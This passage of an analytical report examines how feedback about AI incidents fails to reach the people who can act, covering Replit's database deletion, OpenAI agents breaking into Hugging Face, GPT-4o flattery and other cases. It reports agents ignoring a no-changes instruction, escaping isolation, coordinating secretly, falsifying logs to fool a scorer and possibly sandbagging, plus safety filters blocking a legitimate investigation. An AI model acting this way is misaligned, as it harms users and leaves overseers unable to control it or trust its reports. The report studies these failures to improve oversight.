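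The Air Canada case covers only the deployer's side. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. But the tribunal's main finding applies to any chatbot. It rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A deployer that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to read complaints about them, but not necessarily to forward them to the developer.

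### Replit's deleted database

Replit responded much faster to a complaint in July 2025. Its AI agent writes and runs software from users' descriptions, and it relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an application with the agent and posting about his progress on X. Around 18 July he wrote that it had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent had also told him that he could not get the data back, but he tried Replit's restore function and it worked.

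Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, saw the posts, contacted Lemkin and replied publicly within days. He called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. He said Replit had begun over the weekend to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, so that the agent could not repeat the mistake. He also promised a mode that would let customers plan with the agent without it changing anything.

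The report went from a post by Lemkin, a Replit customer, to the chief executive and then to the engineers, bypassing the support queue. Lemkin had a large audience of potential Replit customers, and someone with 50 followers could not count on the same response. Lemkin and the chief executive also both had a stake in the events they described.

Replit could act quickly because separating the databases limits the damage no matter why the model ignored an instruction. But the separation protects only Replit's customers. The model would still have the same tendency at every other company that gave it access to live data, and Masad's reply did not mention passing the case to Anthropic.

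### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research later went to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack.

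The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and, for Hugging Face's actions, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The news does not reach the leaders who handle the July incident |
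| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and responders trace the activity to a security test and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face has detected the break-in | It cuts off the intruder, tells law enforcement and goes public on 16 July |
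| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the disclosure | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Another alert reveals strange activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI starts stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

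An OpenAI team therefore first noticed the forbidden communication more than six weeks before the break-in, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. OpenAI's first public statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Willison dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

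Feedback failed in several ways. The sighting in May was known to one team but not to the people responsible for incidents. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board but seem to have misread the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that another team had seen the board a month earlier. If the responders had known that, they might have suspected a lasting pattern. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the July outage were also unaware of the earlier discovery of the board. Their repair of the service happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new board running by 8 July.

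Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used or who was running them, so it did not know which company to contact. The news reached OpenAI through Hugging Face's public announcement, which OpenAI at first read as a Hugging Face customer. When the two companies did talk, it emerged that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company says when Hugging Face found it.

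OpenAI had warned another company much faster that month. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage to its software service, it told the service's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Unlike an attack by unidentified agents, a software flaw has an obvious owner and an established route for private reports, called coordinated disclosure.

It took seven days from the end of the break-in to establish whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, but a quicker answer might have protected OpenAI, where they were still active and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July.

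Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of who knew what. METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's response. Without the messages from 27 June, nobody can rule out that the responders understood the danger and let the test continue to get the results.

### When agents act faster than a report can travel

In the pharmacy example, each day saved would have spared families a wrong answer. When an agent finishes the harmful act in seconds, as Replit's did, a complaint comes too late to limit the damage and can only help prevent the next case. The customer then depends on safeguards already in place, such as restricted permissions or a working backup.

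A response delay of several hours can be too long even when an attack continues for days. According to Willison's account of a talk by OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first getting into Hugging Face's systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained control of the research cluster in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop them. A support form that staff read the next morning would have come too late to prevent either takeover.

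People also could not have followed the agents' conversation as it happened. The 70,000 messages and files appeared over about five days, or roughly ten a minute. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed about eight days without sleep to read them.

Hugging Face also used AI to keep up with the attack. A language model sorted its security alerts and helped to spot the break-in, and AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters, which are meant to prevent attacks, blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

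OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors models' written reasoning, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the alert was genuine and still let the test run, so this rule would have required them to pause it. OpenAI also says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what these agents had done.

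A pause costs something too. Sidhu and colleagues warn that growing numbers of alerts already burden the people who have to check them.

### When the agent's account is false

Reports from people also depend on their knowing what happened, and people using an agent often know only what it tells them. Lemkin might have given up on his data if he had believed Replit's agent. A complaint based on an agent's false statement passes the error on to the company.

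The agents at OpenAI had altered some of the logs, so checking the logs may not reveal what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. A transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. The agents' written reasoning indicates that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer rather than human investigators. They wrongly expected the scorer to read the transcripts. All the false entries the researchers noticed were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

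The three researchers' own method had a related weakness. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their search for false entries missed some that they later found by other means.

This is a problem for the framework of Ezell and colleagues, which relies heavily on activity logs and reasoning. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An investigator can compare the log with records the agent cannot change, such as those of the website it visited. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's own record of the attack was some of the best evidence. A third party's report may therefore be more reliable than the deployer's logs, but the third party has to find out where to send it.

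### Staff who notice what tests miss

An agent can also mislead people by doing poor work and presenting it as its best. A researcher who relies on the results could conclude that a good idea does not work. An open refusal would be useful feedback, because the person who set the task would know that it was not done.

After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI newsletter Transformer reported that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the company would probably be unable to catch the model if it covertly underperformed. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. His remark did not establish that the model was doing so.

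Staff who use a model in their own work can expose failures that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring access for some users.

A developer's staff are unusually well placed to give this kind of feedback. Many are expert users who can recognise a solution that should have worked, and their colleagues can run a controlled test and retrain the model.

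A deployer would find covert underperformance much harder to detect. Suppose a model completes 15% of difficult programming tasks when it does its best, but only 10% when the description of the work leads it to hold back. In 20 tasks, it would complete about three in the first case and two in the second. The deployer would need about 690 independent tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need to suspect that the description mattered, and customers have no reason to complain if they receive a plausible explanation of why something could not be done.

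## Whether feedback failure recurs across incidents

Users, staff or software often detected a problem weeks before the company changed its product, so failed feedback may be a common cause of harm from language models. The pattern could also arise because investigators tend to look for missed warnings, while warnings that somebody acted on are rarely reported. We can't distinguish between these explanations by looking only at cases that went badly.

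### How few systems-theoretic studies exist

By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a CAST analysis of a chatbot or AI agent failure. MIT PSAS, a university group that promotes Leveson's methods, lists publications from September 2023 to January 2026 on high-speed trains, helicopters, medical laboratories and a naval shipyard, but none on a chatbot or agent.

Researchers who apply systems theory to AI mostly try to foresee accidents. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which relies on the same kind of control structure as CAST but can begin before anything has gone wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to trace how people could lose control of an AI system. Its worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents, rather than a past incident. *Systematic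 Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes CAST for investigating serious AI incidents, but the completed investigations it cites concern NASA, the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

Some larger studies of AI incidents borrow parts of Leveson's approach. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws on the first two steps of STPA but describes its analysis as less structured than a real application of the method. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and records which harms and failures occurred together. It treats each pairing as an association and does not claim that the failure caused the harm.

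### A care-management algorithm

Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, have come closest to testing whether AI incidents share causes. They reviewed 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, focusing on those in which someone suffered or narrowly escaped tangible harm. They found seven types of loss and 14 hazards, or dangerous states that can lead to a loss.

The most common losses were injury or death, and property damage. These came mainly from AI systems that move, which had failed to keep a minimum distance from people or objects. Losses of freedom and of income or benefits were also common, mainly where software helped make social, judicial or workplace decisions. The losses and hazards therefore recurred, but Walsh and Schulker did not count how often feedback failed.

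They then applied CAST to one incident, in which a health system used an algorithm, not a language model, to choose patients for a care programme with limited places. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

The developers had trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. But some groups use less care than they need, so their claims make them look healthier than they are. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other sick Black patients had been left out of it.

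Walsh and Schulker examined why each group of people had acted as it did:

- Administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see, and received no information about how well it performed in use.
- Engineers knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and also received no results from use.
- Doctors trusted the model, which enrolled patients automatically, and had similar biases when they assigned patients themselves.

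The analysts concluded that all three groups lacked feedback on the model's decisions and performance. They suggested tracking how many active chronic conditions the enrolled patients had. If the hospitals had compared that number by race, they could have seen the disparity without waiting for outside researchers.

The analysts blamed the problem only partly on missing feedback. They did not list missing feedback among the doctors' own reasons, and they thought the algorithm had too much authority. They considered having the algorithm advise doctors instead, but noted that this would help only if the doctors did not share its bias.

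*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same incident to poor risk perception. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as a stand-in for need hid it. Both explanations can be true, because results from the hospitals might have corrected the developers' belief. But a researcher counting causes would record "feedback" from one analysis and "risk perception" from the other.

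### Misnamed cities on Google Maps

In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (2026), Google's Ruben Barroso uses CAST to analyze an error that users did report. Google Maps had imported a US Census dataset in which some place names had an extra word, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The dataset passed Google's checks, and the word "balance" appeared on the public map. After users reported the wrong names, Google corrected some by hand, then withdrew the dataset.

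In its ordinary root cause analysis, Google found that its evaluation tool could not detect wrong city names and that its import policy did not specify which states to sample. Barroso's maps mark four states as free of problems and six as containing misnamed cities. If staff had checked four of the 50 states at random, they would have had a 59% chance of missing all six.

According to the CAST analysis, the team that imported the dataset thought its policy would catch any problem. Earlier datasets had been uniform across the country, and the team had never imported city information from the census. The engineers were slow to withdraw the dataset because they did not think it was necessary. They did not know how many cities had the wrong name, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible for the decision.

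Feedback on the care-management algorithm was missing, while Google received its users' reports but misjudged how serious they were. Barroso does not give the times between steps, so we can't tell how much sooner Google would have fixed the map if it had judged the reports correctly. Neither case involved a language model.

### Eighteen incidents compared

There are no comparable CAST analyses of language-model incidents, but enough is known about some incidents for a rough comparison. The table lists 18, including two that involved image generators. Where an incident had more than one failure, the table first lists the one that did most to prevent or delay a change. "None" means the main fault was not in the feedback or the delay caused no known harm. "Allegation" includes accounts by users and employees that no court has tested.

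| Incident | First known signal | Who held it | Time to a change | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney" | Forum post, November 2022 | Microsoft customer service | About 3 months | Filtered | Journalism |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Customer's screenshot, February 2023 | An airline representative | Unknown | Unclear | Court finding |
| Copilot Designer | Employee's reports, from December 2023 | Microsoft managers and security staff | About 14 weeks | Filtered | Allegation, journalism |
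| Adam Raine's messages | Automated flags, December 2024 | OpenAI's software, if it ran at the time | None before his death about 4 months later | Unclear | Allegation |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leak | Researchers' report, January 2025 | Microsoft's security response centre | About 4 months | None (no known harm) | Journalism |
| ChatGPT users in distress | Emails, March 2025 | OpenAI executives | About 5 months | Missing, delayed | Journalism |
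| GPT-4o's flattery | Testers' doubts, before 24 April 2025 | People approving the launch | 3 days after release began | Misread, missing | Company admission |
| Older GPT-4o version restored | Altman's public statement, April 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive | About 3 months | Knowingly not acted on | Journalism |
| Grok's images | Requests seen by a worker, spring 2025 | Safety staff, then managers | At least 7 months | Knowingly not acted on, missing, filtered | Journalism |
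| Tumbler Ridge | Automated flag, June 2025 | OpenAI's reviewers | Up to 8 months for new police referral rules | Filtered | Company admission, allegation |
| Replit's deleted database | Customer's posts, July 2025 | Replit's chief executive | Days | None (missing safeguard) | Journalism |
| Claude's three faults | Users' complaints, August 2025 | Anthropic | 30 days from first fault to first fix | Missing | Company admission |
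| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters' questions, August 2025 | Meta | Under 2 weeks | None (faulty rules) | Company admission, journalism |
| Claude data leak | Researcher's report, October 2025 | Person screening reports | 5 days to accept the report | Filtered | Company admission |
| Codex start-up fault | User's bug report, January 2026 | OpenAI | 1 day, after about 100 days unreported | Missing | Allegation |
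| Claude Code's decline | Users' complaints, March 2026 | Anthropic | 34 days for the first of three changes | Misread, missing | Company admission |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Forbidden messages, late May 2026 | One OpenAI team | More than 7 weeks | Filtered, misread | Company admission |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's report, June 2026 | Anthropic and US officials | Under 3 weeks | Unclear | Journalism |

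Feedback failure was the main problem in 10 of the 18 incidents. The feedback was filtered in five of these, missing in three and misread in two. In two other incidents, people probably understood the problem and did not act on it. Three more had a different main fault or no known harm, and the remaining three are too unclear to classify.

Many changes took months, but delay was not the main failure in any of the incidents. The delay usually happened because a representative did not recognise a product, a test did not measure the fault, or a team did not tell the people responsible for incidents. Counting both the delay and its cause would count one problem twice and make feedback look worse than it was.

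Several labels depend on disputed facts. If OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, and if the people who approved the GPT-4o update understood the testers' warning, the number of feedback failures falls from 10 to 8. If all three unclear cases turn out to be feedback failures, it rises to 13. Another reader could also reasonably label some cases differently.

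The evidence is also uneven. For six of the ten feedback failures, it comes at least partly from a company's admission, which is good evidence of a fault, but the company may have left out less flattering ones. The only court finding, on Air Canada, does not establish what the airline did with the complaint. Eleven of the 18 incidents concern OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish long postmortems, and outsiders can find fewer feedback failures at a company that publishes nothing.

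### Finding what the method looks for

CAST includes questions about feedback, and Leveson lists inadequate feedback, reporting and learning among the common systemic causes of accidents, along with complacency, production pressure, poor maintenance and badly managed change. Someone who starts from that list will probably find a feedback problem.

An article from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, calls this effect "What You Look For Is What You Find". It notes that accident analysis usually starts from a ready-made model, such as STAMP. Investigators using the aviation system that Ezell and colleagues describe would sort causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. They might classify a complaint that stalled at a support desk as an organisational influence, without mentioning feedback.

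Using STAMP also raises a logical problem. Because it traces so many bad decisions to a wrong process model, an analyst can nearly always think of some information that would have led to a better decision. "Feedback failed" then means only that people did not foresee what happened.

But CAST does not always identify feedback as the main cause. According to its summary on the MIT list, the shipyard study of suicides and other self-destructive behaviour among sailors found poor feedback mechanisms, too few resources and mistaken assumptions about the sailors' resilience. The list's summary of a study of a laboratory error cites poor communication, economic pressure and weak regulation. Its summary of a third CAST study, on a helicopter that flies to offshore platforms under exemptions from the usual rules, does not mention feedback.

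People who do not use CAST also describe feedback failures, so the pattern is not just a product of Leveson's questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in their postmortems that their tests had missed faults that users noticed. In Microsoft's incident records, people rather than monitors reported a much larger share of generative AI incidents than of other incidents.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer some explanations, though. In a critique of root cause analysis, Barroso argues that investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, simple, fixable and politically acceptable. A missing test or dashboard meets all four conditions, and it is easier for a company to publish that it lacked the right signal than that it wanted the growth.

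### Warnings that stand out afterwards

To see how far hindsight can mislead, suppose a company launches 200 updates a year, and testers say 40 of them feel slightly off. Four launches go badly, including three of those 40. An investigator who studies only the bad launches will find an ignored warning in three out of four.

Of the 40 updates that felt slightly off, 37 caused no trouble, so a manager who blocked all 40 launches would usually have been wrong. But the warnings were useful, because updates with a warning went badly 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those without one. That difference justified more testing, if not blocking the launch, and a manager who did nothing gave the warnings too little weight.

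In at least six of the 18 incidents, someone inside the company had identified the warning before the outcome was known: GPT-4o's flattery, Tumbler Ridge, the emails from distressed users, Copilot Designer, Grok's images and the Hugging Face break-in. Hindsight can still make these warnings look clearer than they were, but investigators did not have to search for them afterwards among unread reports.

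The objection is much stronger for the forum post about Sydney and the early complaints about Claude, which resembled many others. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that when an organisation has no effective system for learning from small incidents, people can see the precursors of a disaster only in hindsight. If he is right, poor feedback may be why a warning looked ordinary at the time. Grouping complaints by product version, for instance, might have revealed a pattern.

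### Incidents that nobody publishes

Published cases leave out most of the faults that companies fix quickly. According to a slide from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues AI risks, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Near misses are probably even less likely to become public.

Larger collections do not solve this problem if they all draw on the same kind of source. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined three incident databases into 9,705 news articles and found that 6,893 of them described actions taken in response. They had to add categories to an existing list of safety measures, including one for avoidance and denial. Their collection can show how companies respond after a story is published, but not how often an engineer reads an early complaint and fixes the problem before it becomes news.

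Suppose a company has 1,000 faults in a year. Feedback works for 950 of them, which the company fixes within hours, and fails for the other 50, which last for weeks. Journalists report one of the 950 and 20 of the 50. Then 20 of the 21 published incidents (95%) involve failed feedback, although feedback failed for only 5% of faults.

The published incidents therefore don't show that the company's feedback usually fails. Feedback may still matter a great deal, since a fault was 380 times as likely to reach the news when feedback failed (40% compared with about 0.1%). Some of that difference could arise because subtle faults may be both harder to notice and harder to fix. Nobody can estimate how much of it comes from feedback without information about the 950 quiet repairs.

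The published record includes a few problems that companies caught early. Meta found the problem with the twelfth version of its AI characters in an A/B test, and Anthropic reversed a faulty Opus 4.1 update after 56.5 hours. These cases are not a fair comparison group because there are too few of them and the companies chose to disclose them.

### How far the word can stretch

Nearly any incident can count as a feedback failure if the term is defined loosely enough. For example, an analyst could call the Microsoft 365 Copilot repair "delayed feedback" because it took about four months, even though a faster report would not have prevented any known harm.

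Calling an incident a feedback failure can also shift attention away from a company's choices. In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to the National Law Review, her complaint alleges that the developers intentionally gave their systems human-like qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. If nobody at the company saw the boy's conversations, an analyst could call that missing feedback. But if the allegation is true, the design was deliberate, and better reports would help only if the company was willing to change it.

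A stricter rule would make the claim possible to disprove. To record a feedback failure, the analyst would have to name the signal, the person who needed it, and something that person could have done before the harm, and give some reason to think they would have done it. If any of these were missing, the analyst would write "none" or "unclear", as the table does for six incidents.

The rule can excuse a company that avoids finding out about problems. For example, a manager who tells staff not to measure distress will never receive a distress report, and outsiders may be unable to show what the manager would have done with one. That case counts as both missing feedback and knowing inaction.

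### When the warning arrived and the decision was wrong

Kroll and colleagues argue that in cases such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger*, people knew the dangers beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They dispute the idea that disasters are usually unforeseeable. If language-model incidents are similar, better feedback would give the people in charge more warnings, but they would still not act on them.

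The *Challenger* disaster shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations. Kroll and colleagues write that some people across NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, while Leveson emphasises that those who decided to launch did not. Whether an organisation "knew" about a risk depends on which people one means, and in a large organisation at least one person nearly always knew about it.

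In two of the 18 incidents, feedback was fast and something else was at fault. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The complaint reached Replit quickly, but the damage was already done because a safeguard was missing. At Meta, the problem was the judgement of the staff who had approved the chatbot rules.

Incentives probably mattered more in two other incidents, and a clearer complaint form would have changed little in either. OpenAI kept an older version of GPT-4o for its technical abilities even though Altman had acknowledged its flattery, and the scandal over Grok's images brought xAI more users.

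Feedback can also fail because of incentives. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities concerning a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences between the two aircraft. The pilots lacked this information because the company had an incentive to withhold it. An investigator who recorded only the missing information would correctly identify what the pilots needed, but the incentive would remain, and the company could withhold something else next time.

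Asking whether the missing information would have changed the decision is the best way to separate these causes. Anthropic began repairing Claude's servers once it understood the faults, so better feedback would probably have shortened that incident. At the Texas City refinery, by contrast, managers already had the audit findings. Grok's case is probably closer to Texas City, but xAI has not published the messages needed to settle the question.

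### A study that could settle the question

A proper test would begin with faults, not with published incidents. It could proceed as follows:

1. Several companies run their current tests on old versions of their products and on stored conversations. This finds past faults whether or not anyone noticed them at the time.
2. Researchers match each fault that harmed someone with a near miss, meaning a fault of similar seriousness that reached a similar number of users but harmed nobody.
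3. Assistants prepare a file on each fault. The file contains every warning that the responsible team received over the same number of weeks, including the irrelevant ones, and stops before any harm or repair.
4. Two people who do not know the outcome read each file independently and record any problems with feedback, incentives, staffing or design. Half of the matched pairs go to people using CAST and half to people using the aviation classification.
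5. The researchers compare how often feedback failed in the two groups of faults.

Some of the near misses need to be faults that the company did not catch in time but that did no harm for another reason, such as a working backup or users who ignored the bad advice. If the company had caught them all in time, feedback would have worked in every case by definition, and the comparison would be circular.

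If feedback failed in 60% of the harmful faults and 58% of the near misses, such failures would be normal at these companies and would explain little. If it failed in 60% of the harmful faults but 20% of the near misses, feedback failure would be a plausible cause, though not a proven one. If only the people using CAST found that gap, the method would probably explain it.

The study would need about 97 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 390 in each group to detect a difference between 60% and 50%. Reading that many files twice would be a lot of work, so language models might have to do some of it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which eight models classified incident reports and researchers compared the results with those of two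 experts. The study would need a similar check, because deciding why someone ignored a warning is harder than sorting news reports by topic.

The readers might also guess how an incident ended from the tone of the emails or the size of the file. The researchers could ask the readers to guess, then check whether they did better than chance. If they did, the blinding would have failed and hindsight could still affect the results.

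A company could further reduce the hindsight problem by carrying out an STPA before launch. The STPA would record which feedback people thought necessary before anything went wrong, so an investigator could compare the incident with that record instead of inventing the ideal warning afterwards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that investigators could also reuse the STPA's control structure to begin a CAST analysis quickly.

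The main obstacle is access to internal records. Even the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover OpenAI's response, which this study would need. An easier pilot could use the 100 public incidents that Walsh and Schulker reviewed. Their selection criteria covered both tangible harms and near misses, so researchers could hide the outcomes from two reviewers and ask them to look for feedback failures. Public reports rarely show who inside a company knew what, so many answers would be "unclear". But the pilot would at least show whether the two reviewers can agree on what a feedback failure is.

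## Changes that analysts and companies have proposed

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared what 11 AI developers publish about monitoring their products after release. They read each company's safety framework and related policies, and counted a practice only if the documents described it explicitly. Six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI) described a channel for reporting problems, eight described a bug bounty, and four described a way for staff to raise concerns. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to trace problems into products that other companies build on their models. Microsoft offers customers a tool for monitoring their own applications. NVIDIA watermarks its models' output, which can show that a model made a picture but not that the picture harmed anyone. Neither method sends a customer's complaint back to the developer.

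The survey covers only public documents, so it can't show what companies do in practice. For example, Google DeepMind's documents mention no reporting channel, although Google's Gemini chatbot has a feedback form. Anthropic's documents describe a channel, but Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of a data leak within an hour.

Developers publish even less about how their models affect people who use them through other products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on transparency. The developers averaged 15% for information about these downstream effects, the lowest score of any area.

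Most proposals for repairing feedback come from company postmortems and academic papers, and few come from systems-theoretic analysis. The table lists the main proposals by the stage of feedback they would repair.

| Stage | Proposed change | Origin | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Test live systems continuously, and have staff use the public version | Company postmortems | Missing |
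| Noticing | Publish anonymised results of a model's decisions | CAST analysis | Missing |
| Intake | Collect the public's reports on one system and look for patterns | Academic paper | Missing, filtered |
| Triage | Compare complaints with a log of recent changes | Academic papers, company postmortem | Delayed |
| Escalation | Protect staff who report a danger | Expert report, legislation | Filtered |
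| Decision | Let testers' doubts block a release | Company postmortem | Misread |
| Decision | Make one person responsible for each repair | Leveson's CAST method | Filtered, delayed |
| Checking | Tell people what happened to their reports | Academic paper | Missing, if people would otherwise stop reporting |
| Checking | Investigate why a fault came back | Leveson's CAST method | Any of the four |

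### Noticing faults sooner

Anthropic plans continuous tests, wider staff use of the public version of Claude Code, and "soak periods", in which a risky change runs for a while in limited use before everyone gets it.

A soak period works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day, and the company tests a change on 2% of them for five days. Those 100,000 sessions would normally produce about 100 complaints, give or take 10. If the change damages one session in ten, and one damaged session in 100 leads to a complaint, there will be about 200 complaints and the fault will be obvious. If it damages one session in 1,000, there will be only one extra complaint, which is too few to notice, and the company will release the change to everyone and damage 1,000 sessions a day.

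OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let volunteers try some updates before launch and give the company direct feedback. Volunteers might well have reported GPT-4o's flattery, but they would probably have revealed less about how it affected someone in a mental health crisis, because people in crisis seldom sign up to test software.

Walsh and Schulker made four recommendations after their CAST analysis of the hospital algorithm:

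- include medical experts and a diverse panel in designing and reviewing the algorithm
- predict patients' health instead of their costs
- collect and publish the algorithm's decisions without names, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how it treats each group
- try other ways of dividing the work, such as having the algorithm check doctors' decisions

Only the third remedy is mainly about feedback, even though the analysis found feedback missing everywhere. A chatbot company could do something similar by regularly publishing how often its chatbot had encouraged a delusion in a random sample of conversations. This would be harder than at the hospital, which already had a record of each decision and each patient's illnesses, because someone would first have to judge what counted as encouragement.

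### Collecting reports and looking for patterns

One bad experience with a chatbot may be a fluke, but many similar ones probably have a common cause. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to find such patterns:

1. An organisation takes charge and decides which system to cover. It may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency or charity.
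2. People affected by the system report specific experiences. They may include users' relatives as well as users.
3. The organisation combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
4. It acts when the reports meet a condition, such as an unusually high rate of one problem.
5. The action depends on who is in charge. A developer can restore an earlier version, a hospital can warn its doctors, and a charity can go to the press or to court.
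6. The organisation tells the public, or the people who reported the problem, what it found and what changed.

The main model for these proposals is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. A report that someone fell ill after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the illness, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Officials therefore look for illnesses that appear more often than expected. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think officials could have identified this group sooner by breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start.

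They also took inspiration from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its reports come largely from professionals trained to recognize hazards, while anyone could report on a chatbot. Public reports could describe problems that experts had not thought of, but they would be harder to interpret.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, so the customer gets an answer. The Federal Trade Commission does not provide this. Academics have found patterns across the bureau's complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from such patterns.

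The fourth step requires statistics. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write to it in Spanish. If they have problems and report them at the same rates as other users, about 20 of the first 200 reports should come from them. If 36 do, something is probably wrong, because chance would produce at least that many less than once in 1,000 times. But an organisation that keeps checking will eventually see a false pattern. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm at each check, ten checks as reports accumulate raise the overall risk to about 19%. An earlier method by some of the same researchers uses a sequential test, which sets a stricter standard at each check to keep the overall risk low.

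Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X may have done this informally in April 2025, by showing OpenAI how many people had noticed GPT-4o's flattery. Accounts of delusions on Reddit, some of which had been going on for weeks, looked more like separate personal tragedies. The researchers acknowledge that this is speculation, and the flattery was also easier to fix.

A formal system would give people like the mother in Utah somewhere to report, but it would miss users who enjoy the flattery and have no relative watching. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The closest example they describe is a hospital system that analysed doctors' comments on software that writes notes of medical appointments. It could reveal problems such as errors about medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

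### Matching complaints with recent changes

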